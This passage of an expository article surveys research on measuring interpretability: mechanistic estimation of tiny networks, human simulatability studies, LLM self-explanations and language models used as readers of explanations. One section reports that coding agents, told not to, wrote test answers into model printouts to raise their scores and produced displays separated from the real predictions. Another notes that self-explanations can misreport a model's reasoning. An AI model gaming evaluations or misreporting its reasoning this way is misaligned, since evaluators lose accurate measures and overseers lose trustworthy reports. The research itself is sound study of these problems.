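Researchers disagree about whether large networks have further obstacles. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe neurons that contribute to several features at once, and large weights between parts of a model that are never active together. These weights suggest a function that doesn't exist. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for such obstacles, and that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of improved image networks are easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also find individual neurons in language models easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Even if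 Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap are right, readable neurons may not be enough for ARC's purposes, since Neuron 2 is very easy to interpret and the accuracy of its network is still unexplained.

### Readers who took up the challenge

ARC challenged readers to find a method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so the method has to do well on average over many copies of the network, each with noise added to its weights.

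At least two people tried in the comments on the post. One found a formula that explains 99.2% of the variance in the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, though closer to 95% in some subsets of the data. It uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. This fits ARC's own reading of three of these neurons as leave-one-out maximums. Such a maximum equals the largest number unless that number is left out, and then it equals the second-largest, so it depends on how long ago the largest appeared. But the commenter had fitted the formula to runs of the network and could only partly explain how the weights produce it. The commenter also hadn't looked at most of the other neurons or found out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

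Keane, the other reader, changed the inputs and found that the network was right 100% of the time when he set every number except the two largest to zero. Disabling almost any neuron badly hurt its accuracy, so none of the 16 seemed to be spare. He also found that the network represents its answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest.

ARC's reply was encouraging, but asked Keane to turn the argument into an estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He then worked out which neurons are active at each step for each pair of positions. Once these are known, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and the remaining steps reduce to a single matrix multiplication. He posted code for this, saying he wasn't sure he had followed the brief exactly. His analysis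 describes how the network handles two large numbers, but doesn't estimate how often it goes wrong with ten.

### Shorter proofs

Proof length is another way to measure understanding. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that pick the largest number in a list. They wanted to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value.

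The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. For lists of four numbers between 1 and 64, that takes about 17 million runs. Someone who understands how the network works can prove something about many lists at once, which takes less computing. The hand-built network above is an extreme case, since its proof takes one line and covers infinitely many inputs.

A proof's length alone doesn't show how good it is, because "the accuracy is at least 0%" has a very short proof. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method as a trade-off between how close the minimum is to the real accuracy and how little computing the program needs. If the explanation is wrong about the network, the minimum will be far below the real accuracy.

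Gross and colleagues found that more understanding led to shorter proofs, and that they could use the closeness of the guarantee to judge how faithful an explanation was. But they tested only one-layer networks on a toy task, one part of the proof remained long, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the networks.

The main obstacle was that small, patternless errors accumulated. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. A hundred errors of up to 0.01 could then add up to 1. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they will typically add up to about 0.1 or less. A proof can't assume this, but a mechanistic estimate can, because it only has to be a good guess. Wu (2024) worked on such an estimate for the same task in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*.

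### Progress on networks that nobody has trained

ARC has since had more success with networks whose weights are random. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026), ARC estimates the average output of such a network without running it. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, roughly how the neurons' values are distributed. This is easy for one neuron. If *z* follows a standard normal distribution, the average of ReLU(*z*) can be calculated without sampling, and is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40.

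For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computing for the same error. These networks have over 300,000 weights, so size is not the main reason the 432-parameter network is so difficult. In a random network, the neurons' values nearly follow bell curves, so the method only has to track small deviations from them. Training can make particular, more complicated deviations important, and the method doesn't identify which ones to track.

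Even for random networks, the method breaks down as the number of layers grows, so ARC launched a contest for better methods in June 2026. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still called trained networks challenging "even for tiny models". According to the organisers' forum post *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the two rounds carried $150,000 in prizes, and the second closed to entries on 17 October. Contestants could use language models, which can now do some of this work themselves. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a language model wrote the weights of recurrent networks that gave the right output for every possible input.

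In December 2026, ARC abandoned a stronger version of its central conjecture. The original conjecture, called the matching sampling principle in *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025), is that some mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as random sampling, given suitable advice about the network's structure. The stronger version was that it can always do better. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/*N*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so its squared errors at all budgets add up to infinity. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimate could always keep this sum finite. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the stronger version, though not to the original principle, and that ARC checked it with the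 proof-checking language Lean.

"Mechanistic" still has only an informal definition. Hilton and colleagues had hoped to replace it with a formal test, in which any estimate that strictly beats sampling would count as mechanistic, but the counterexample rules out the strongest versions of this idea. They also point out that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run the model on carefully spaced inputs instead of random ones, often beat random sampling without being mechanistic. So a low squared error doesn't prove that a person or an algorithm has understood the network, and somebody still has to look at how the estimate works.

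### Knowing the accuracy without knowing the answers

Mechanistic estimates and simulatability scores measure different things. Someone who knows the 432-parameter network's task, but not its weights, would score 50% on a balanced test like Hase and Bansal's, where the network is right half the time. Knowing that the network's overall accuracy is 95.3% wouldn't help them, because they still wouldn't know which lists it gets wrong.

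Neyman and colleagues say they want algorithmic rather than human understanding, so ARC isn't trying to help people make such predictions. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC accepts that its approach is "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but "perhaps not" interpretability. It wants to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, which may be far too rare to find by sampling. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, it happens once in $10^{18}$ cases. Sampling would need about that many runs to detect it, but someone who knows about the three events can estimate each probability separately, from about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

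The measure therefore leaves out some knowledge that would help a person predict the network's behaviour. Keane's finding that the network is always right when the other eight numbers are zero implies that its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. A reader who knew this could guess that the network is more likely to be right on a list with two large numbers and eight close to zero than on a list with several large ones. The earlier experiments tried to measure this kind of intuition. It might well raise someone's score on a balanced test, but nobody has run one with these networks.

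## Testing what an explanation adds to people's predictions

People can't read the weights of a film-review classifier the way ARC read those of its smallest networks. They usually get an explanation instead, such as a list of the words that mattered most for one output. If they then predict the network's outputs well, they may have learned from the explanation, guessed correctly, or found the output in the explanation itself.

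### Right answers and giveaways

As with the wine classifier earlier, someone who knows the right answers can predict an accurate model's outputs without knowing anything about the model. If a model labels 90% of reviews correctly, this person predicts 90% of its labels on ordinary reviews, but only 50% on a set balanced so that the model labels half the reviews correctly.

Balancing also works for readers who sometimes mislabel reviews. When the model mislabels a review, a reader matches it only by making the same mistake. A reader who picks the right label 80% of the time, whether or not the model is right, scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% on ordinary reviews and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% on balanced ones.

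Even with a balanced set of reviews, people can predict the model's answers better than chance without knowing anything about it if the same reviews mislead both them and the model, as sarcastic ones might. Suppose a reader classifies 90% of the reviews the model gets right correctly, but only 60% of those it gets wrong. If they always predict that the model will agree with them, they score 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%. Researchers therefore also need to measure how well people predict without the explanation.

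*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports that people project their own beliefs onto an image classifier, so they predict it better when it is right than when it is wrong. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), participants expected an AI system to be mostly correct, and found explanations more helpful when it was wrong. An accurate model is rarely wrong, so a test that doesn't balance its right and wrong answers has few items on which an explanation could make much difference. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, separately scores how often people pick the model's answer and how often they pick the right bird.

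A separate problem is that an explanation can give away the model's output. Including the model's predicted probability does this directly, but wording can do it too. Someone who reads "The reviewer calls the film a waste of time" would probably guess that the output is "negative", even if they learn nothing about how the model works. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a score that measures how much explanations help an observer while controlling for such leaks.

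### Five methods, before and after

Hase and Bansal guarded against both problems by balancing the test inputs, testing people before and after they saw explanations, and never explaining the inputs for which people had to predict the model's output. They also required an answer for every input, so that a method couldn't score well by covering only easy cases.

One of their two networks classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. The other used facts about a person, such as education and occupation, to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and was right 83% of the time. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation:

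| Method | What the reader sees for one input |
|---|---|
| LIME | five words or facts with weights, from a linear model fitted to the network's outputs on similar inputs |
| Anchor | a rule that makes the same output very likely whenever it applies |
| Prototype | the most similar stored case, and which features matter for the similarity |
| Decision boundary | a series of small edits that ends with the opposite output |
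| Composite | a combination of the other four |

Prototype explanations come from a network that classifies by comparing inputs with stored cases, so people in that group were predicting a different model.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted its output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. In the what-if test, they saw an input, its true label and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version. They then made the prediction again with an explanation of the original input. Half of the edits changed the model's output.

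Before seeing explanations, participants were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. This table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed by afterwards, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data:

| Method | Reviews | Incomes | Forward | What-if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | **+11.3 ± 8.8** | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
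| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | -2.6 ± 9.6 | **+9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | -1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | -0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | -2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. Hase and Bansal somewhat overstate the evidence when they call these clear improvements, because with 20 comparisons and a 5% threshold, we would expect about one significant result even if no explanation had any effect. The intervals are also so wide that most of the methods could have raised accuracy by ten points without the study detecting it.

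Averaged over all answers, accuracy didn't change in the forward test but rose by about six points in the what-if test, where all five methods had positive estimates. Seeing the questions a second time could explain some of that rise, although a second attempt didn't help in the forward test. A likelier reason is that people had the explanation in front of them during the what-if test, while in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned, which some said was difficult.

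An explanation of one output can also be irrelevant to the output people have to predict. For one review with a positive output, the Anchor rule was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and people couldn't use it to predict the new output. Only seven of 13 answers to this question were right after people saw explanations, and no method improved their accuracy. LIME was more useful for a review that read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". It gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, and neither word changed in the edited version. The output stayed positive. Five of six people with LIME or Prototype explanations predicted this, up from three of six before they saw the explanations.

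### Ratings are a poor substitute

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite explanations were among the highest rated for both kinds of data, but did not clearly improve the accuracy of people's predictions. Prototype explanations had the lowest average rating for the income data, although they produced the only significant gain in the what-if test.

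Individual ratings didn't predict correct answers in the what-if test either. When a rating rose from 4 to 5, the estimated change in accuracy was between -2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for reviews, and between -2.6 and +5.3 for incomes. These ranges don't rule out a moderate relationship, since five points per step would add up to 15 points between a rating of 3 and a rating of 6. Hase and Bansal therefore say they haven't shown that ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

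Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found a similar gap with 200 people and a task in which prior knowledge was useless. A simulated classifier sorted wavy lines by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. People could see a heatmap during the test because it showed where to look without giving away the answer. The researchers shifted the heatmap so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell on the right stretch.

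Average accuracy was 69% with a fully correct heatmap and 53% with the least correct one, where 50% is what guessing would give. Yet 37% of people with the least correct heatmap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with the fully correct one. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heatmap was fully correct (0.28 to 0.43), but most correlations were close to zero when it was not.

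Asking people only to describe the rule would have missed some who could use it. With the correct heatmap, 23 of 51 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the outputs, but only 12 of these 23 named peaks and valleys when asked what the AI looked for. The others may have had an intuition they couldn't put into words. Every group saw a heatmap, so the study can't show how much a correct heatmap improves predictions compared with no heatmap.

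### Editing hotel reviews to change the output

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that predicting a model's output may be too hard a test after only a few examples. A person might not know how all the words in a review combine, but still know that certain words push the output one way. The researchers therefore had people edit reviews to lower the model's confidence in its output, a version of the inverse task in which people can keep trying.

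The two models judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One was a logistic regression with a weight for each word, which was right 88% of the time, and the other was BERT, a neural language model, which was right 90% of the time. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, so their own judgement of a review gives them little help in predicting a model's answer.

The 173 participants from Mechanical Turk each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they had less to remember. For each review, they guessed the model's output and then had three minutes to edit the review to flip that output without changing what it said about the stay. They could see the model's confidence change as they edited. Highlighted words showed the explanation on training reviews but not on test reviews.

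For BERT, some people saw local explanations, which are calculated separately for each review. These came from LIME or from integrated gradients, which adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from a neutral starting point to the actual review. Others saw the weights of a linear model trained to copy BERT's outputs on 13,700 other hotel reviews. The linear model had a fidelity of 88%, and its weights are global, so a word has the same weight in every review. One group also got lists of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each class.

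| Explanation of BERT during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Test reviews flipped | Drop in confidence in the test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Stand-in's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Stand-in's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. Someone who ignored BERT and tried to spot fake reviews themselves, with the usual 60% accuracy, would match BERT's answers 58% of the time, about as often as these groups did. These scores include guesses from the start of the session, before people had seen many explanations, so they may understate what people knew by the end.

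When editing, however, people who had seen the word lists flipped 18.7 percentage points more test reviews than people without explanations (95% interval 10.8 to 26.6). The stand-in's weights without the lists had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. The logistic regression's own weights barely helped. People who had seen them lowered its confidence by 8.9 points in the test, compared with 5.9 points for those who hadn't. This difference is significant at the 5% level according to the paper's text, but only at the 10% level according to its table.

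Arora and colleagues present the result as a success for global explanations, but the lists may have helped more than the weights. A list of 40 words is easy to learn, whereas highlights differ from review to review, and the reader has to work out what they have in common. A fair comparison would also have given people lists of the words that LIME or integrated gradients highlighted most often. Participants worked online, so some could have copied the lists down instead of remembering them.

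The edits also show that people can follow an explanation closely without benefiting from it. In the LIME group, 67% of the first words people replaced were among the most strongly highlighted fifth, the highest share for any explanation. But editing these words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the stand-in.

### Asking a language model to explain itself

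Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether an explanation written by the model itself helps people predict how GPT-4 will answer a related question. For example, one question is whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the model answers no. The follow-up question is whether they could if they were modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

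The 28 volunteers were students, most of whom used language models often. They first predicted GPT-4's answers to the follow-up questions from its original answers alone. They then predicted again with its explanation, which was either step-by-step reasoning written before the original answer or a justification written after it. They had to choose yes or no each time, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers used seven methods to create the follow-ups, such as replacing a word, changing "all" to "some" or reversing an assumption.

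After people saw the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The accuracy gain is about 14 more right answers out of 700, with 100 questions of each of seven types. Hong and Roth report no interval or significance test for it, and it could easily be chance. The change in accuracy ranged from a two-point fall to a six-point rise across the seven types, although they write in their abstract that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy. People did worst when the follow-up reversed an assumption, getting 36% right before the explanation and 40% after it.

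Participants' comments suggest why the average gain is so small. Explanations helped when they included a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. When the follow-up was almost a paraphrase of the original question, people could often just repeat the original answer. Some explanations were misleading. One that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs led a participant to abandon a correct prediction and expect the model to call police work dangerous.

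The researchers also had two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, make the same kind of predictions. Unlike the volunteers, the models could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. With GPT-4's explanations, the models' accuracy rose by about 30 and 17 percentage points, respectively, far more than the volunteers' did. But GPT-3.5 also guessed more often, on about 84% of questions with explanations compared with 53% without. On the questions the models attempted, their accuracy rose by only two to three points on average, about as much as people's did. (Some rows in the published tables must contain errors, because they show more right answers than guesses.) Explanations therefore made both people and models much more ready to commit to an answer, but apparently did little to improve their choice of answer.

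### A model's account of itself as evidence

A parameter is part of the calculation that produces the output, so in the flat-price models one more bathroom always adds $350,000 when nothing else changes. But if a language model generates a sentence stating that it ignored a patient's age, that sentence is itself an output and may not accurately describe how the weights produced the diagnosis. A reader has to check it against the model's behaviour, for example by changing the patient's age and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

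Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this kind of check on 18 language models, with other language models making the predictions. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and income. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieve:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

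If accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, the score is 0.07/0.20, or 35%. Self-explanations scored between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's study scored about 5%.

An explanation can improve predictions without reporting the model's own reasoning, because it may simply contain useful information about the case. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The replacements provided 88% to 95% of the original benefit. Self-explanations seem to contain some information about the model that other models can't provide, but any model that can reason about the case can provide most of what helps the predictor. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found the same pattern for questions about short texts. One model's step-by-step reasoning raised a machine judge's accuracy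 by 24 percentage points when the judge predicted that model, and by 18 points on average when it predicted other models.

Self-explanations can also mislead predictors. In Mayne's study, between 5% and 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it wouldn't intervene when the numbers were equal. A reader who believed this explanation would have predicted that the car would also go straight when the men and women changed places, but GPT-5.2 made it swerve.

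The linear stand-in for BERT is an intermediate case. Its weights are fixed numbers, though not BERT's own parameters, and they give a definite prediction for every review, so researchers could measure how often the stand-in agreed with BERT before showing it to anyone. It is often unclear what a model's written self-explanation implies for a new case, and the model can write a different one next time, but people can read it even when the model has far too many weights to inspect. Mayne and colleagues tested only situations in which models had no clear reason to misreport their reasoning, and leave open whether the explanations would be as informative if models had such a reason.

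## Language models as stand-ins for human readers

Comparing a handful of displays can take hundreds of people; the worksheet study collected about 5,600 usable answers from 930. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) asked a language model, instead of people, to predict a classifier's outputs. They tested 24,560 combinations of classifier, explanation and prompt, with 20 predictions for each, at a cost of about seven dollars.

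A language model also allows cleaner comparisons between displays, because it can take the same test with each one. It carries nothing over from earlier sessions, whereas people can't forget an explanation they have seen. Other researchers can repeat the test later, as long as the company behind the model still offers that version.

### What a stand-in has to get right

A researcher who wants to know how many outputs people would predict correctly needs a machine reader that scores about the same as people. Finding out which of two displays is better requires less. Suppose people's average scores with displays A and B are $h_A$ and $h_B$, and the machine's scores are higher by $e_A$ and $e_B$. The machine's two scores then differ by

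$$(h_A - h_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

The machine is certain to rank the displays as people do if $e_A$ and $e_B$ differ by less than $h_A$ and $h_B$ do. If people score 70% with A and 60% with B, a machine that scores 95% and 80% gets the ranking right, although it is far better than people at the task, but one that scores 95% and 96% gets it wrong. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which compares 14 models with the results of five human studies, gives a similar condition for preserving a ranking.

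This condition can fail in at least two ways. The language model may be able to answer correctly without the display, which makes all displays look equally good. The things that are hard for it may also differ from those that are hard for people. People make slips in multiplication, forget constants and lose track of weights that are out of sight, whereas a language model normally has the display in its prompt the whole time.

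### Two hundred questions about a printed model

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had another reason to use a machine reader in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*. They expect AI agents to do more data analysis, and want models that agents can understand. They measure the share of questions that a language model answers correctly when it sees only a fitted model's printed text.

For each question, a program generates data from a known formula, fits the model to the data and prints it. If the formula is $3x_0 + 2x_1$ plus noise, with a third input that has no effect, a linear model might print as

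$$y = 2.98x_0 + 1.97x_1 + 0.03x_2 + 0.01$$

The 200 questions fall into six groups:

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Which input matters most? |
| Point simulation | 43 | What is the output for this input? |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | How much does the output change if $x_0$ rises by 1? |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | Which value of $x_0$ gives an output of 8.5? |
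| Structural understanding | 28 | Can a reader compute the output in ten operations or fewer? |
| Complex function simulation | 37 | What is the output when the data follow a curve or a threshold? |

The second group is forward simulation, the third is what-if prediction and the fourth is the inverse task. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the reader. In the published example, it passed three questions about the linear model above but failed the inverse question. With the other inputs at zero, that question takes one subtraction and one division, (8.5 - 0.01)/2.98, which gives about 2.85.

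Some of the test's correct answers come from the formula behind the data instead of from the fitted model, so a model that fits badly can lose points even if its text is clear.

### Optimising the score

Singh and colleagues then had two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, repeatedly rewrite a model's program. After each change, the agent saw how accurate the model was on 65 real datasets and how many of 43 questions GPT-4o got right, and tried to improve both. Nine runs produced 467 new models.

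An agent that can see the questions can write the answers into the printed text. The researchers told the agents not to do this, but some did anyway, most often Codex at its highest effort setting. As a safeguard, the researchers hid the other 157 questions from the agents. Models whose printed text contained answers scored well on the visible questions and much worse on the hidden ones. Among the remaining models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.65. This correlation may be inflated, because the researchers had first removed the models whose two scores differed most.

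These are some of the scores on the hidden questions. The last column ranks models by accuracy on the real datasets, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

| Model | Questions passed | Accuracy rank |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| Small tree (eight leaves) | 0.66 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
| TabPFN, a large neural network for tables | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| HingeEBM, an evolved additive model | 0.71 | 0.19 |
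| TeacherStudentRuleSpline, another evolved model | 0.80 | 0.36 |

HingeEBM is nearly as accurate as TabPFN and scored slightly higher than linear regression on readability, but that 0.02 lead is only about three questions out of 157. The pass rates also depend heavily on the exact questions. Across all models, GPT-4o passed a visible question with twelve active inputs 24% of the time, and three hidden questions with seven to nine active inputs 90% of the time.

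### A printed equation and a hidden correction

HingeEBM's text gives a linear equation but leaves out the second additive model that corrects the output whenever that equation misses enough of the pattern in the data. The text also mislabels the method as "Ridge Regression".

Singh and colleagues fitted HingeEBM to data in which the effect of $x_2$ has a slope of 0.3 below zero and 1.5 above. The printed equation was

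$$y = 1.9688x_0 + 0.5194x_1 + 1.5351x_2 - 0.1190$$

If $x_2$ is -2 and the other inputs are zero, this gives -3.19. The formula behind the data gives -0.6, and the full model is presumably close to that, since the hidden part captures the bend. So a reader who does the arithmetic correctly would still be wrong by about 2.6.

HingeEBM can still pass most of the questions, probably because much of the test data is simple enough for the printed equation to be nearly right. On the real datasets, the hidden part can improve accuracy by any amount without lengthening the text. The table therefore combines readability on made-up data with accuracy on real data, and nobody tested whether the printed text predicts the model's outputs on the real data. A fidelity score for each printed equation would have shown this.

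In eight of the ten evolved models that the researchers examined closely, the display was optimised separately from the predictions. An agent rewarded for both accuracy and readable text has an obvious reason to separate the two. A person designing a display for human readers could also separate them, but would be more likely to call the display a simplified explanation.

The printed text was useful to AI agents that analyse data. The researchers gave the evolved models to four such agents, and GPT-4o graded the agents' reports on 13 datasets by comparing them with expert analyses. Average scores rose by between 8% and 73%, while pointing the agents to two existing packages of readable models made little difference. These scores are again a machine's judgement, though one informed by experts' work.

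### Stricter readers

Singh and colleagues checked whether the ranking depended on GPT-4o by having two other models answer the questions for 41 of the fitted models. The new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.83 for GPT-5.4 and 0.85 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the ranking stayed broadly the same.

Individual scores changed much more. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, TabPFN and an ordinary additive model scored almost zero, a large collection of trees fell from 0.53 to 0.15, and the smallest trees scored higher than before. The researchers attribute many of the drops to GPT-5.4 declining to answer when the text didn't contain the information. GPT-4o tended to guess and was sometimes right, so TabPFN's score of 0.17 with GPT-4o may be close to what a reader can get without learning anything from the text.

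When GPT-5.4 was the reader during optimisation, the agents produced different models, mostly linear ones and small trees. The most readable passed 73% of the hidden questions, compared with 69% for ordinary linear regression. Changing the reader changed which kind of model did best, but the agents could still improve on the standard models.

All three readers are now much weaker than the best models. A current model with a calculator would probably get nearly every question right if the text contained the answer. The score would then measure only whether the information is there, and a regression with 20 similar weights would look as readable as one with two large weights. Such a score would be fine for designing tools for agents, but it would miss the differences that matter most to people.

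The score also depends on the format in which a model is presented. An ordinary additive model scored badly because its curves were printed as long tables of numbers. If a response curve with a hump were plotted instead, a person would see the hump at a glance. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people.

### A network with 125,000 weights

The agents in that study could choose what to print. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) instead trained small image classifiers and pasted all their parameters into a prompt for Claude Opus 5.5. Each classifier had about 125,000 parameters, nearly 300 times as many as the AlgZoo network that ARC's researchers failed to explain. He gave Claude no tools and did not name the dataset or the classes.

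Ahmed was testing a report by Takehi and colleagues that GPT-6 Astra can look at a small network's weights and name the game it plays. His first question was which dataset the network had been trained on:

| Trained on | Network's accuracy | Correct answers | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photos of animals and vehicles) | 82% | 2 of 2 | 90–92% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 98% | 0 of 2 | 80–85% |
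| Cats and dogs | 88% | 1 of 2 | 30–35% |
| Fast food | 53–58% | 0 of 3 | 45–60% |

The model misidentified the Japanese characters as MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, and all three fast-food networks as CIFAR-10, another well-known dataset.

To find out where the correct answers came from, Ahmed changed the order of the CIFAR-10 outputs. The network worked as before, but the vehicles were now outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found that these four outputs belonged together, but then assumed the standard order and read the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly. When Ahmed scrambled the weights completely, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

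Claude made another confident misreading on a second version of the question, which asked what the images showed and what each output meant. One network sorted satellite images into six kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy. Claude said with 70% confidence that the network classified animal photos, and it got none of the six classes right. It correctly noticed that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, but concluded that this output meant "frog" rather than "trees".

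Claude was much better at local calculations. From the running averages stored in one network, it worked out that training had stopped after about three steps. Each step keeps 90% of the old average, so after three steps the starting value still has a weight of $0.9^3$, or 0.729, which is recognisable in the stored numbers.

Claude hardly followed the calculation through the middle layers. It reported tracing only 7 of 77 channels in a late layer in one answer, and estimating effects on the output from 10 to 18 of 78 hidden units in another. These self-reports may be inaccurate, but some of its mistakes are consistent with them. For example, Claude used 10 of the 78 units to argue that evidence for cats and dogs was strongest at the top of the image, where heads and ears would be, but across all 78 units the evidence was strongest one row lower.

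Claude could hardly have computed an output by hand, and Ahmed didn't ask it to. Running one image through the first of his networks takes about 2.9 million multiplications, while Claude could write at most 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in one reply. It had to rely on something like intuition, much of which came from famous datasets rather than the network. Ahmed mentions other language models that were trained to read weights and used code for part of the calculation. They simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy. His own results are mostly from single runs, and a model with access to code might do far better.

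### Predicting outputs without the explanation

Familiar subject matter causes a similar problem when the machine reader gets an explanation instead of weights. In ConSim, the explanations are "concepts", which are directions in a text classifier's internal values, each described by the words that activate it most. The reader learns which concepts matter for each class, usually sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier is right on half of the texts.

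Three readers (GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5) ranked the methods for finding concepts in nearly the same order, and all ranked the same method first. But when the classes had their real names, explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o mini's accuracy. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts without using the concepts. They therefore replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", and the explanations clearly helped.

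Poché and colleagues examined both versions more closely in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using four newer but fairly small readers. With real class names, readers scored above 70% on several datasets when they saw only a description of the task, with no examples of the classifier's outputs. On such a balanced test, scores that high mean the readers shared many of the classifier's mistakes, perhaps because the same texts were hard for both.

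The content of the explanation had little effect on the scores. For a classifier of short biographies, one method described the concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counted against dentists. The average score was 71.2% with either method. Telling the reader to imitate the classifier, even when the two disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

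Hiding the class names created a new problem, because an explanation could score well just by revealing them. The researchers added a fake method that uses the class names as concepts, so its explanation for Class_0 is just "surgeon". This method gives no information about how the classifier works, but it scored higher than every real method. A real method could also raise its score this way, for example by listing "scalpel" and "operation". Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't help much, since synonyms reveal them too.

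Poché and colleagues recommend including this fake method in every test with hidden names, to show how much a reader gains from decoding the labels. They also recommend using more texts that the classifier gets wrong, several readers, and tasks that are new or hard enough that readers can't solve them directly. In their own tests, explanations helped most when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

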